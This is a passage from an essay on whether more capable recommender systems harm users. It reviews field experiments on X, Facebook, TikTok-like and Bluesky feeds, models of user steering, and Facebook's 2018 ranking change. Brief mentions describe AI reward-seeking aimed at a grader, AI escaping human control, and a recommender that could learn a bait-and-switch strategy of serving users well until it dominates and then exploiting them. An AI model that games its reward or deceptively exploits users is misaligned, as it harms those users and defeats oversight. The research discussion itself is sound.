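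The kind of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured probably doesn't apply to today's rankers. It requires a model that has a representation of its grader and acts on it. X's model only predicts what users will do, and the system pursues engagement because of the formula that weights those predictions, not because the model has learned engagement as a goal. The finding is more relevant to chatbots that recommend things and to recommenders that companies train by reinforcement learning to produce engagement directly.

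Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that it is often better to train a system to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards than to build the preferences into training, because the predictions then remain useful if the objective changes. A platform that decided to give replies less weight, for example, would still benefit from a better model of who will reply to what. Until then, the platform would use the better predictions with the old weights.

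Selection for traits does carry over, because it needs no grader and no motives. X's formula contains no term for anger, but if angry posts are more likely to draw replies, they will still gain a larger share of the feed, and an experiment that compares two versions of the ranker by replies will tend to favour the version that shows more angry posts. The Price equation also implies that a trait can't spread if no post has it, so new kinds of bait have to come from the people who write posts, who have good reason to try them when they see what the ranker promotes.

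Improving a recommender can also change how much people use it, which laboratory experiments hold fixed. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that people rely more on AI systems, and give them more freedom, as the systems improve. The paper is about AI that escapes human control, but the point also applies to a feed. Suppose a better recommender does 10% less harm per hour, and people respond by using it 20% longer. Total harm then rises by 8%, and whether users are worse off depends on what they gain from each hour and what they would otherwise have done with the extra time.

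## What experiments on real platforms show

A direct test would randomly assign users to one of two recommenders with the same objective but different capability, then compare how well off the two groups were. Most published field experiments test something else, such as the effect of switching the ranking algorithm off or changing its objective.

Switching a recommender off is a very large drop in capability, so these experiments give only coarse evidence on the question. For example, comparing the four-attribute feed with a chronological one would usually show that ranking helped, but would not reveal the decline after the peak.

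### What engagement ranking picks

One approach is to ask users to judge individual posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones.

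| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row comes closest to measuring welfare, and its effects are small. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a reader comparing one random tweet from each timeline would prefer the ranked tweet about 52% of the time, or 45% of the time for political tweets.

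The overall result slightly supports the argument for benefit. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, yet they barely preferred its tweets. The political result supports the argument for harm. Together the two results best fit the third view, because the same algorithm with the same objective did slightly better than the chronological feed overall but worse on politics, where engagement often comes from anger. The ranked tweets made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that provoke strong feelings in general.

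Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by how much that person wanted to see them. The new top ten contained less anger and less hostility between parties, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them, so a platform that could choose from its whole catalogue might do better.

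The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. This probably made their answers more reflective than their reactions in ordinary use, which is an advantage if welfare means considered judgement.

Replies may explain part of the gap between what people engage with and what they want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the 715 American users of X whose "For You" feeds tended to amplify posts that conflicted with their stated values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the conflict appeared mainly in what people replied to. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions.

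That is a small share, but X's formula gives replies a lot of weight. If all the other interactions were likes and the system's predictions matched these proportions, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score with X's 2023 weights and about 42% with its 2026 weights. Stanford HAI summarises the study as finding that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which seems too broad if the problem lies in such a rare kind of engagement.

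The study was observational, so it can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the algorithm learning from angry replies. Epstein told 404 Media that the mismatch was worse for Democrats, possibly because X has more right-wing posts or because Democrats are more likely to reply to posts they dislike. Either way, the finding supports the third view more than the first, because predicting likes better would apparently have moved these feeds towards users' values, while predicting replies better would have moved them away.

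### Living with the algorithm on or off

Judging posts one at a time can't show how months of using a feed affect someone. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, including the control groups. Time spent fell by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram.

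With the chronological feed, Facebook users saw less uncivil content, but the share of their feed that came from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to about 4.5%. The algorithm had evidently been promoting uncivil content while filtering out some material from untrustworthy sources. Polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

These results are evidence against the claim that engagement ranking was rapidly radicalising Facebook's users. We can learn much less from them about users' welfare, since someone might spend 21% less time on Facebook because the feed has become dull or because it has become easier to stop using.

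*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured users' wellbeing. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Around three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

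Switching it on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off lowered the index by 0.06, a change too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Neither had a significant effect on wellbeing.

A finding of "no significant effect" still leaves a range of effects that the data do not rule out. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimate is a loss of wellbeing of 0.033 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies a 95% range from a gain of about 0.035 to a loss of about 0.10. A loss of 0.10 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. For people who switched it off, the range runs from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.05.

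The second range is more informative, because if X's algorithm had been making its typical user much worse off, seven weeks without it should have produced a gain larger than 0.03. Wellbeing might take longer than that to recover, and about one in seven participants admitted not sticking to their assigned feed most of the time, which would dilute any effect. Even so, this is some of the best evidence against a large average harm from ranking. The data are equally compatible with no effect, so they don't show that ranking helps.

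The experiment also provides evidence on whether recommenders change their users. People who switched the algorithm on shifted towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy questions and current news. They also started to follow new accounts, which made posts by conservative accounts 60% more common in their *chronological* feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

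This shift did not require long-term planning. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one. The result therefore supports the point that short-sighted systems can shift preferences too. It gives less support to Russell's claim that algorithms push people towards extremes, because neither partisanship nor hostility between parties changed significantly. It also does not show that the shift was bad for users, who might well endorse their new opinions.

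The result weakens the evidence from experiments that only switch an algorithm off, because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effects. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

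### Ranking without knowledge of the user

Chronological feeds remove the ranking and also restrict the feed to accounts that the user follows. An experiment in India avoided changing both at once and came closer to varying the recommender's capability alone.

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users, which the paper gives the pseudonym TipTop. The platform's algorithm ranks posts using a list of preference weights for each user, learned from that user's past behaviour. In February 2023, the platform replaced these lists with random numbers for 2 million users, which in effect gave them randomly chosen posts. Another 6 million users kept the normal system as a control group.

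This in effect removes everything the recommender had learned about a person and leaves the rest of the system in place. It changes the recommender's capability while keeping its objective nearly fixed, although the change is much larger than any platform makes from one year to the next.

Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read posts in Hindi. In the first month, people with random feeds spent 35% less time on the app, a drop of about two and a half hours from seven. Kalra also counted "toxic" posts, with a focus on attacks on India's Muslim minority. A post counted as toxic if a Google classifier scored its text above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares users by how toxic their feeds were before the experiment.

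| Users | Toxic posts seen in a month, normal feed | Toxic posts seen in a month, random feed | Change in all posts viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic fifth | 10 | 13 | no fall |
| Average | 19 | 14 | −14% |
| Most toxic fifth | 38 | 19 | −23% |

The algorithm had been showing each group more of what its members already tended to look at. This protected people who had seen little abuse, and they saw about 30% more abuse when personalisation stopped. That supports the argument that a more capable recommender would benefit its users, because the system had learned what these people didn't want and showed them less of it.

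For the most toxic fifth, personalisation doubled the number of toxic posts. Whether this harmed them depends on why they were looking. They may have held these views and enjoyed seeing them expressed, or they may have been unable to look away. The behaviour fits the first explanation fairly well. When the toxic posts became scarcer, these users shared a larger proportion of the ones they saw, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other apps. Kalra concludes that their tastes were largely fixed. (People on the receiving end of the abuse had no such choice, but they are a separate group from the users whose welfare is at issue here.)

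A survey of more than 8,000 people also found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points. TipTop's users rarely follow one another, so followed accounts can't explain this null result as they might on Facebook. Either the algorithm had done little to change people's opinions, or the changes outlasted the feed that caused them.

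People with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts on average, but this overstates how much milder the feed was, because they also viewed 14% fewer posts overall. The share of viewed posts that were toxic fell by only about 15%, so roughly half of the reduction came from people using the app less.

Kalra infers from the fall in usage that people value personalisation. This treats time spent as evidence of welfare, which the third view disputes. Kalra's original plan for the experiment was better suited to settling the matter, because it included surveying users about their wellbeing and asking how much they would pay for personalised recommendations.

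### Changing what the algorithm aims at

Other experiments keep a ranking algorithm and change its objective. They can show how much of a feed's effect comes from that objective, but not whether greater capability does harm.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, which gave William Brady and colleagues unusual control over the algorithms. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third gave less prominence to people who post very heavily, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive discussion more likely.

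Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed.

Enjoyment is a reasonable but incomplete measure of welfare, so this is evidence that an engagement objective can serve users worse than an available alternative. The increase after the election suggests that the amount of outrage an engagement ranker selects depends on how much outrage people are producing and reacting to. A recommender may therefore go from harmless to unpleasant in a tense month, even if its objective stays the same.

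The results are only weak evidence against an inevitable trade-off between healthy discussion and engagement, although Brady argues that they challenge the idea. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The researchers' ranker therefore had little measurable success at increasing engagement, and another feed could easily match it. Matching the rankers at X and Meta could be harder, because those companies have far more data and far better models. The instructions in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) also required participants to use Bluesky in certain ways for all eight weeks, which would have hidden part of any tendency to gradually stop using it.

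Removing toxic content can lower engagement with a platform. Researchers gave 742 users a browser extension that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The participants consumed 23% less content on Facebook, not counting what the extension hid. This suggests that toxic posts hold attention, which is a premise of the argument for harm, but it doesn't show whether people missed those posts or were relieved to be rid of them.

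X may have found a cheaper fix. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' findings by saying that the company had known that angry replies led to more ragebait. In July 2026, Bier said, X gave predicted replies "a 15x boost" when the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (In the published code the weight rises from 5 to 20, which adds 15 rather than multiplying by it.)

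The boost may have helped because it lifts friends' posts above strangers' posts, and strangers may be the main source of ragebait. In the earlier example, a higher reply weight put the political jab above the hiking photos, but both of those posts came from friends. Bier's figure comes from a social media post rather than a published experiment. If it is even roughly right, this one change in the objective improved feeds more than a year of better prediction is likely to have harmed them.

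### Making the recommender stronger

Platforms themselves compare stronger and weaker recommenders constantly, but what they disclose from these tests is mostly about engagement.

Meta has disclosed the most. In October 2023 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent by 7% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram that year. In July 2025 he reported gains of 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter, which he also attributed to better recommendations. A year later Meta reported the increase of over 4% in time spent on Reels and the ranking improvement that added 0.15% to Instagram sessions.

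All of these figures measure engagement rather than welfare. They strongly support the premise, which every side accepts, that more capable recommenders get more engagement. By using the word "quality", Zuckerberg adds the disputed claim that people spent more time because they were getting something better.

The figures also suggest that further work on feeds can still noticeably increase time spent. Removing Instagram's algorithm in 2020 reduced time spent by 11%, so a gain of 6% in one quarter of 2025 is about half as large as the effect of the whole algorithm five years earlier. The comparison is rough, because Instagram had become much more of a video app by 2025 and companies have an incentive to report their best quarters. Still, it suggests that the 4% gain from Netflix's recommender over a standard method is a poor guide to social media.

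Published tests that vary the recommender's strength, keep its objective fixed and measure users' welfare are much harder to find. The Spotify podcast trial varied strength but did not establish whether listeners were better off. The Wayfair study estimated welfare under a stronger and a weaker recommender, but it simulated the shopping and was about furniture. Kalra's experiment is the closest equivalent for a social feed, and it compares a trained recommender with one that has no information about its users.

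Part of the difficulty is statistical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations in a single survey, an experiment needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people in each group. Suppose that switching on an entire ranking algorithm lowers wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, the most that Gauthier and colleagues' data comfortably allow, and raises time spent by a quarter, roughly as on Facebook. Suppose also that harm grows in proportion to time spent. An improvement that raises time by 5% would then lower wellbeing by 0.02, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group. An improvement of 0.15% would take about 44 million.

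Academics could just about manage the first experiment, but unlike platforms, they don't have access to last year's model. A platform could leave a random group of users on an old model for a year and survey them alongside everyone else. If feeds are already past the point where users' welfare peaks, recent improvements would do more harm than the assumption of proportional harm implies, and a smaller experiment could detect it.

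More announcements like Meta's will not settle whether a more capable recommender is worse for its users. To show that its recommender was getting better for them, a company would have to report what people thought of the time they spent.

### Quitting and cutting back

Researchers have measured welfare more directly in experiments where people stop using social media. These experiments compare using an app with not using it, so they test the whole product and not only its recommender.

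Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked how much money each person would need to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Among the 61% who would accept less than $102, they paid a random group to deactivate their accounts. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, became a little happier and less politically polarised, and knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment.

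*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a much larger version from 2020, in which people left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the presidential election. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried milder measures with about 2,000 Americans. They paid some participants to spend less time on social media and other tempting phone apps for three weeks, and gave others a tool for setting their own daily limits.

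| Intervention | Change in wellbeing, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks (2018) | +0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook for six weeks (2020) | +0.06 |
| Leaving Instagram for six weeks (2020) | +0.04 |
| Payment for using apps less | +0.09 |
| Self-imposed limits | +0.04 (could be zero) |

Every estimate shows a small improvement. An improvement of 0.09 moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The measures differ slightly, and the 2020 control groups also deactivated for the first week, so the 2020 figures are harder to compare with the 2018 one.

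The results fit poorly with the simple argument for benefit, that people use what is good for them. Many participants wanted tens of dollars to give up Facebook, which seems to have made them slightly less happy. In the two-selves model, that can happen only if people misjudge their visits. Alternatively, Facebook may give them things that happiness surveys don't measure, such as news and a sense of what friends are doing. Some may also stay only because other people do, which bears on how users can correct a bad recommender.

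These experiments don't show that recommenders cause the loss in wellbeing, because leaving Facebook also removes its arguments, holiday photos and notifications, and frees an hour a day. Switching off only the ranking on X improved wellbeing by at most about 0.03. The platforms and years differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the harm from social media would remain if feeds were chronological.

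Repeating the same Facebook deactivation experiment every few years would help show whether more capable recommenders are worse for users. Being off Facebook is nearly the same condition each year, however the recommender changes, so if greater capability were making the app steadily worse for people, the benefit of leaving should grow. Changes in the world and in the alternatives to Facebook would complicate the comparison, but it would still measure whether people are better off with the app or without it.

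*Digital Addiction* also gives the best-known estimate of how much use people would rather avoid. Participants given a tool to limit their own use cut it by about 16% over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to and they could have ignored the tool. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model of habits and temptation to the experiment and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

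The number is large enough to matter for the third view. The user in the two-selves example wants five items per session. If 31% of what this person sees is unwanted, the average session has 7.2 items and the moreishness is about 0.69. If moreish posts are no more valuable than others, the user's utility is 2.8, compared with 5 without moreishness. If they are more enjoyable on reflection, as in the second version of the example, utility is 5.5, so the user is better off with some moreishness.

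The two versions give different answers on whether this user is better off than with a feed that has no moreishness. In both, however, a recommender that became more capable by finding still more moreish posts would harm the user. In the second version, the best level of moreishness leaves one item in six unwanted, and 31% is well above that. 31% would be the best level only if value rose with moreishness more than two and a half times as steeply as in the example.

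This is about the most direct field evidence of where people are on the curve, and it favours the argument for harm, with two reservations. First, a platform may raise engagement by finding posts that people want more of, which would help this user. Second, the 31% is an average from a model fitted to data from Americans who agreed to let researchers track their phones, and it applies to a group of apps that included web browsers, not to any single feed.

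### Small averages and missing people

A small average effect can conceal serious harm to a few people. If X's algorithm lowered wellbeing by one standard deviation for one user in thirty and did nothing to anyone else, average wellbeing would fall by 0.033 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues estimated a fall of that size for people who switched the algorithm on, but could not distinguish it from zero. They also say their sample was too small to test reliably which kinds of people the feed affects most.

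Kalra's experiment shows that effects can differ widely between users even when the average is measured precisely. The average user saw fewer toxic posts with a random feed, but a fifth of users saw noticeably more. A regulator who relied on the average and ordered every platform to switch off personalisation would have shown more toxic posts to the people who had taken the least interest in them.

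The results also depend on who takes part. The 2018 deactivation study left out the 39% of people who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook. These people may have been the users who benefited most from Facebook or those most hooked on it. Experiments on adults also provide little evidence about teenagers, who may respond differently to the same feed.

Self-reports may also be biased because people usually know which treatment they are receiving. Someone who has given up Facebook for a month may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. TipTop's users did not know they were in an experiment, so Kalra's usage data are unusually free of this bias. But usage does not measure welfare directly, and the same tends to be true of other measures that avoid the bias.

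The experiments' short length limits what they can show about harms that build slowly. Moods and some opinions can change in seven weeks or three months, but a taste for outrage or a habit of watching short videos could take years to form. Switching an algorithm off for a few weeks might not reverse either.

The hardest effects to measure are those that reach people outside the experiment. Authors write for the feed that most of their audience uses, so when researchers move a few thousand people to a chronological feed, those people still see posts written to win replies under the engagement ranking. Suppose the ranking encourages bait, which lowers everyone's welfare by 3, but also filters out the dullest bait, which raises the welfare of each person who uses the ranking by 1. An experiment would then show a benefit of 1 from a system that leaves each of its users 2 worse off.

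The error could run the other way, since a ranking that helps good authors find an audience also encourages them to write more, which benefits people with chronological feeds too. Kalra's treatment covered 1% of TipTop's users so that authors would not react. This makes the result easier to interpret but leaves out one of the main ways a recommender could help or harm. Measuring that effect would require changing the feed for a whole community at once, such as a country or a language group, and comparing it with communities that kept the old feed.

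## Can users, rivals and designers correct a harmful recommender?

An experiment lasting a few weeks leaves little time for anyone to react to a bad recommender. Over a longer period, users can retrain their feeds or leave, a rival can offer something better, and the company can change the objective. The total harm depends on how long this takes. If a recommender does twice as much harm per day as its predecessor but is fixed after one month instead of twelve, it does a sixth as much harm overall.

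People who expect more capable recommenders to serve users better can argue that greater capability need not lead to greater harm, if harm drives users away or makes designers change the objective. People who expect harm can reply that a more capable system may also weaken this correction by making the feed harder to leave. The two-selves model gives them some support, since its users tolerate a steadily worsening feed and then quit all at once.

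### Steering the feed

Users can correct a recommender without leaving it, by ignoring what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* shows when this is worth the effort. In one example, someone opens a music app to play calm music while working, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The user's reflective side decides whether to play a recommendation, and their impulsive side determines how long they listen. The app maximises listening time, and everyone listens to the singer for longer than to calm music.

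Suppose that a recommendation of calm music is worth 5 to this user and a recommendation of the singer's music is worth 4. If the user plays the singer whenever the app suggests it, the app will keep suggesting the singer. If the user refuses, the refusal shows what sort of listener the user is, and the app switches to calm music. The user gives up 4 now and gains 1 on every later recommendation, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead.

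Write $r_a$ for the value of the tempting item, $r_b$ for the value of the better one, and $\gamma$ for the user's discount factor. Accepting every time is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing once and then getting the better item for good is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusal is the better choice when $\gamma > r_a/r_b$. In terms of the user's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, that means

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

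The right-hand side is the *critical horizon*, which is five recommendations in this example. Users with a longer horizon steer the app's recommendations, while those with a shorter one play the singer every time and are in effect steered by the app.

The critical horizon is longest when the stakes per item are lowest. If the singer is worth 4.9 instead of 4, the user has to look 50 recommendations ahead to gain 0.1 on each. This describes a lot of scrolling fairly well, because no single video is bad enough to be worth resisting.

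Other users matter too, because the app opens with whatever suits its audience as a whole. Suppose the singer holds people's attention for twice as long as calm music, and everyone refuses what they don't want. By the model's formulas, the app will then open with calm music only if at least two in three listeners prefer it. If they do, those listeners get what they want without any foresight. Other listeners with unusual tastes have to refuse what the app opens with to get what they want.

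A button can reduce the price. Suppose that the user can click to show disinterest, at a small cost $c$ in effort. Clicking tells the app what sort of user it has, so the user no longer has to refuse the tempting item every time and can enjoy some of it in the meantime. (The user must still refuse it often enough that the better item brings the app more listening.) The critical horizon falls to

$$\frac{r_b - (k\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a},$$

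where $k$ is the time people spend on the better item divided by the time they spend on the tempting one. The button shortens the horizon as long as $c$ is less than $k\,r_a$, and a cheaper click shortens it more.

The next table applies both formulas, with $r_b = 5$ and $c = 0.5$, to two ways a recommender might become better at finding tempting content.

| Tempting content | Critical horizon without a button | With a button |
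|---|---|---|
| Worth 4, holds attention twice as long | 5 | 3.5 |
| Worth 4, holds attention four times as long | 5 | 4.5 |
| Worth 4.5, holds attention twice as long | 10 | 6.5 |

The button loses most of its benefit if the tempting content holds attention longer, because the user has to refuse more often before the better content becomes more profitable for the app. If the tempting content becomes more enjoyable, users need more foresight to steer away from it, but they lose less if they fail.

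A more capable app can also be easier to steer. In the model, the app learns from a single refusal. If it needed five, the critical horizon in the original example would rise from 5 to about 23, so users need much less patience to steer an app that learns from fewer refusals. The effect of the app's own foresight is less clear. If we hold fixed how strongly other users pull the app towards tempting content, an app that plans further ahead responds to milder resistance. But that pull can grow with foresight, because an app that plans further ahead gains more by testing the tempting content on everybody.

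The model leaves out the people who make the content. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the app can predict how each type of user will behave. Real users are often less sure why their feed shows them what it does. One 17-year-old told Emily Weinstein, an education researcher whose interviews appear in Harvard Gazette, that every refresh brought more posts about prom and that she wanted to see something else. Weinstein says teenagers only partly understand how they shape their feeds.

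### Do the buttons work?

YouTube has offered such buttons for years, and two studies have tested them. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation gave more than 22,000 volunteers a browser extension that added a button to YouTube for rejecting videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback or, in a control group, nothing. Mozilla then counted how many similar videos YouTube recommended. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

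Liu, Wu and Resnick reached a more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

Persistence may explain most of the difference. The automated accounts pressed the button again and again and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers kept watching YouTube as usual, which gave the recommender other evidence about their tastes. If a user presses "Not interested" on celebrity gossip and then watches some, the signals conflict, and a system that maximises watch time is likely to give more weight to the watching.

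Many people also don't know the buttons exist. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% had never heard of "Not interested", though most of those who had heard of it had used it. This fits the Netflix employee's observation that few subscribers rate anything. But people do use controls that someone offers them, as the participants in *Digital Addiction* did when they received a tool for limiting their own app use.

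Plain-language controls are newer. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows users the topics the system has inferred they like in Reels and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. Threads, Meta's text app, added "Dear Algo" in early 2026. A user writes a public post that begins with those words and makes a request, which takes more effort than a click, and the feed then changes for three days.

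These tools should make steering much easier, since a user can write one sentence instead of rejecting dozens of recommendations. There is still little good public evidence that they leave people more satisfied. They also leave the ranker's objective unchanged. A platform loses little by showing fewer posts about football if the user will watch cookery instead. But a request for a feed that is easier to stop reading conflicts with the objective, so the platform has little reason to honour it for longer than it must.

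### Competition between recommenders

If a harmful feed isn't fixed, its users may switch to a better one. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tests this idea in a toy model of a society, whose members play a prisoner's dilemma with each of their contacts in a network. Two players who cooperate do better than two who defect, but a player does better still by defecting against a cooperator. Members tend to copy the strategy of contacts who are doing well, and they try to replace contacts who defect with new ones that a recommender suggests.

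In this model, social good is the share of members who cooperate by the end, and engagement is the number of contacts replaced. The two conflict because members look for new contacts only when they are unhappy with the ones they have, so no one needs the recommender once everyone cooperates.

Carvalho then lets members switch recommenders. Occasionally, a member looks at a random contact and tends to adopt that contact's recommender if the contact is doing better. The simulations have 1,000 members and compare three recommenders, with results averaged over 30 runs. The "aligned" recommender suggests random cooperators, and the "engagement" recommender suggests random members. The "local" rule has no central recommender, so members pick a replacement from the contacts of the person they are dropping.

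| Recommenders at the start | Members who cooperate at the end | Members still using the original majority's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| All local | 0% | – |
| All engagement | 6% | – |
| All aligned | 52% | – |
| 90% local, 10% engagement | 0% | 93% |
| 90% local, 10% aligned | 36% | 43% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% | 44% |

The aligned recommender spreads from a tenth of the population to more than half, whichever recommender the others start with. When the others start with the engagement recommender, cooperation ends up nearly as high as if everybody had used the aligned one from the start. The engagement recommender does not spread even against the local rule.

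This supports the view that competition can correct a bad recommender, but the conditions are very favourable. Members can see how well off their contacts are and can switch without penalty. The losing engagement recommender is also weak, since it suggests people at random. Carvalho trained recommenders by reinforcement learning in smaller networks, but used fixed rules for the competition because training in a network of 1,000 would have taken too much computing power. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether users would abandon a highly capable recommender.

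Carvalho suspects that a recommender that learned while competing might use a "bait-and-switch" strategy, serving people well until most of them had adopted it and then exploiting them. A recommender would need a long planning horizon to discover this strategy by itself, but a company can follow it with a very simple ranker by changing the ranker's objective once it has won the competition.

What rivals compete on also depends on why people choose an app. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open an app, so a rival with a more worthwhile feed would win users. If people instead open whichever app is hardest to resist, rivals will compete to make theirs harder to resist. Instagram launched Reels in 2020 in response to TikTok's success with short videos, so competition spread the format that held people's attention best.

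### Staying because everyone else does

Carvalho's members can change recommender and keep their friends. On most real platforms, someone who leaves the feed leaves the friends behind too.

Suppose a feed makes each user worse off by 3, but being the only one of your friends who is not on it makes you worse off by 5. Everyone stays, although everyone would be better off if they all left together. The harm from the feed can grow to 5 per user before the first person leaves. After that, others may leave quickly, because being off the feed matters less when your friends are off it too.

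Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a trap in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept using theirs, and then how they would value a deactivation that included everyone else.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
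|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to deactivate alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to deactivate | $28 | $10 |
| Users made worse off by the platform's existence | 64% | 48% |

By the standard calculation, the first row would show that TikTok is worth $59 a month to its average user. The second row implies that the average user would rather TikTok didn't exist. Both can be true because someone who quits while others stay misses what everyone else is talking about. This also helps explain why people in the deactivation experiments asked for tens of dollars to leave Facebook and then felt slightly better without it.

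These figures are for whole platforms rather than their recommenders, and college students may worry more than most people about being left out. The figures don't show that the trap is getting worse. But they undermine the two-selves model's assumption that people would leave a feed that was bad for them. In a collective trap, people can knowingly keep using a feed that leaves them worse off than if nobody used the platform.

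A trap also makes capability less likely to lead to correction. A company that makes its feed a little worse for everyone loses hardly any users, so its engagement figures give it no reason to stop. Separating the feed from the network would help. Bluesky lets people switch to a feed someone else has built without losing the accounts they follow, so they don't have to put up with a bad recommender to stay on the network.

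### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

Designers can correct a recommender directly by changing what it maximises. In the best-documented attempt, Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that Facebook's News Feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, instead of content that users would find relevant. He cited research suggesting that interacting with others online is better for people than passively reading and watching, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

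Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the new formula in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. A 1% chance of a substantial comment therefore counted for as much as a 30% chance of a like. The points were then multiplied according to how close the people involved were. The documents also show a commercial motive, since comments and other interactions had been declining in 2017.

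The new objective was arguably a better proxy than time spent, but people comment when they are furious as well as when they care about each other. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party said the negative share of its posts had risen from about half to 80%. The harm thus came partly from authors changing what they posted to suit the formula, which no test on a few thousand users would have detected.

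One remedy that staff proposed to improve users' wellbeing was to stop boosting posts that the system expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. In April 2020, according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change more widely if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, a measure he had also introduced for the sake of users' wellbeing.

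Facebook also corrected the weight it gave the angry emoji. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in October 2021 that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and that its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. The company cut the angry reaction's weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

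In August 2021, three years and seven months after the original announcement, Facebook said it would also give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

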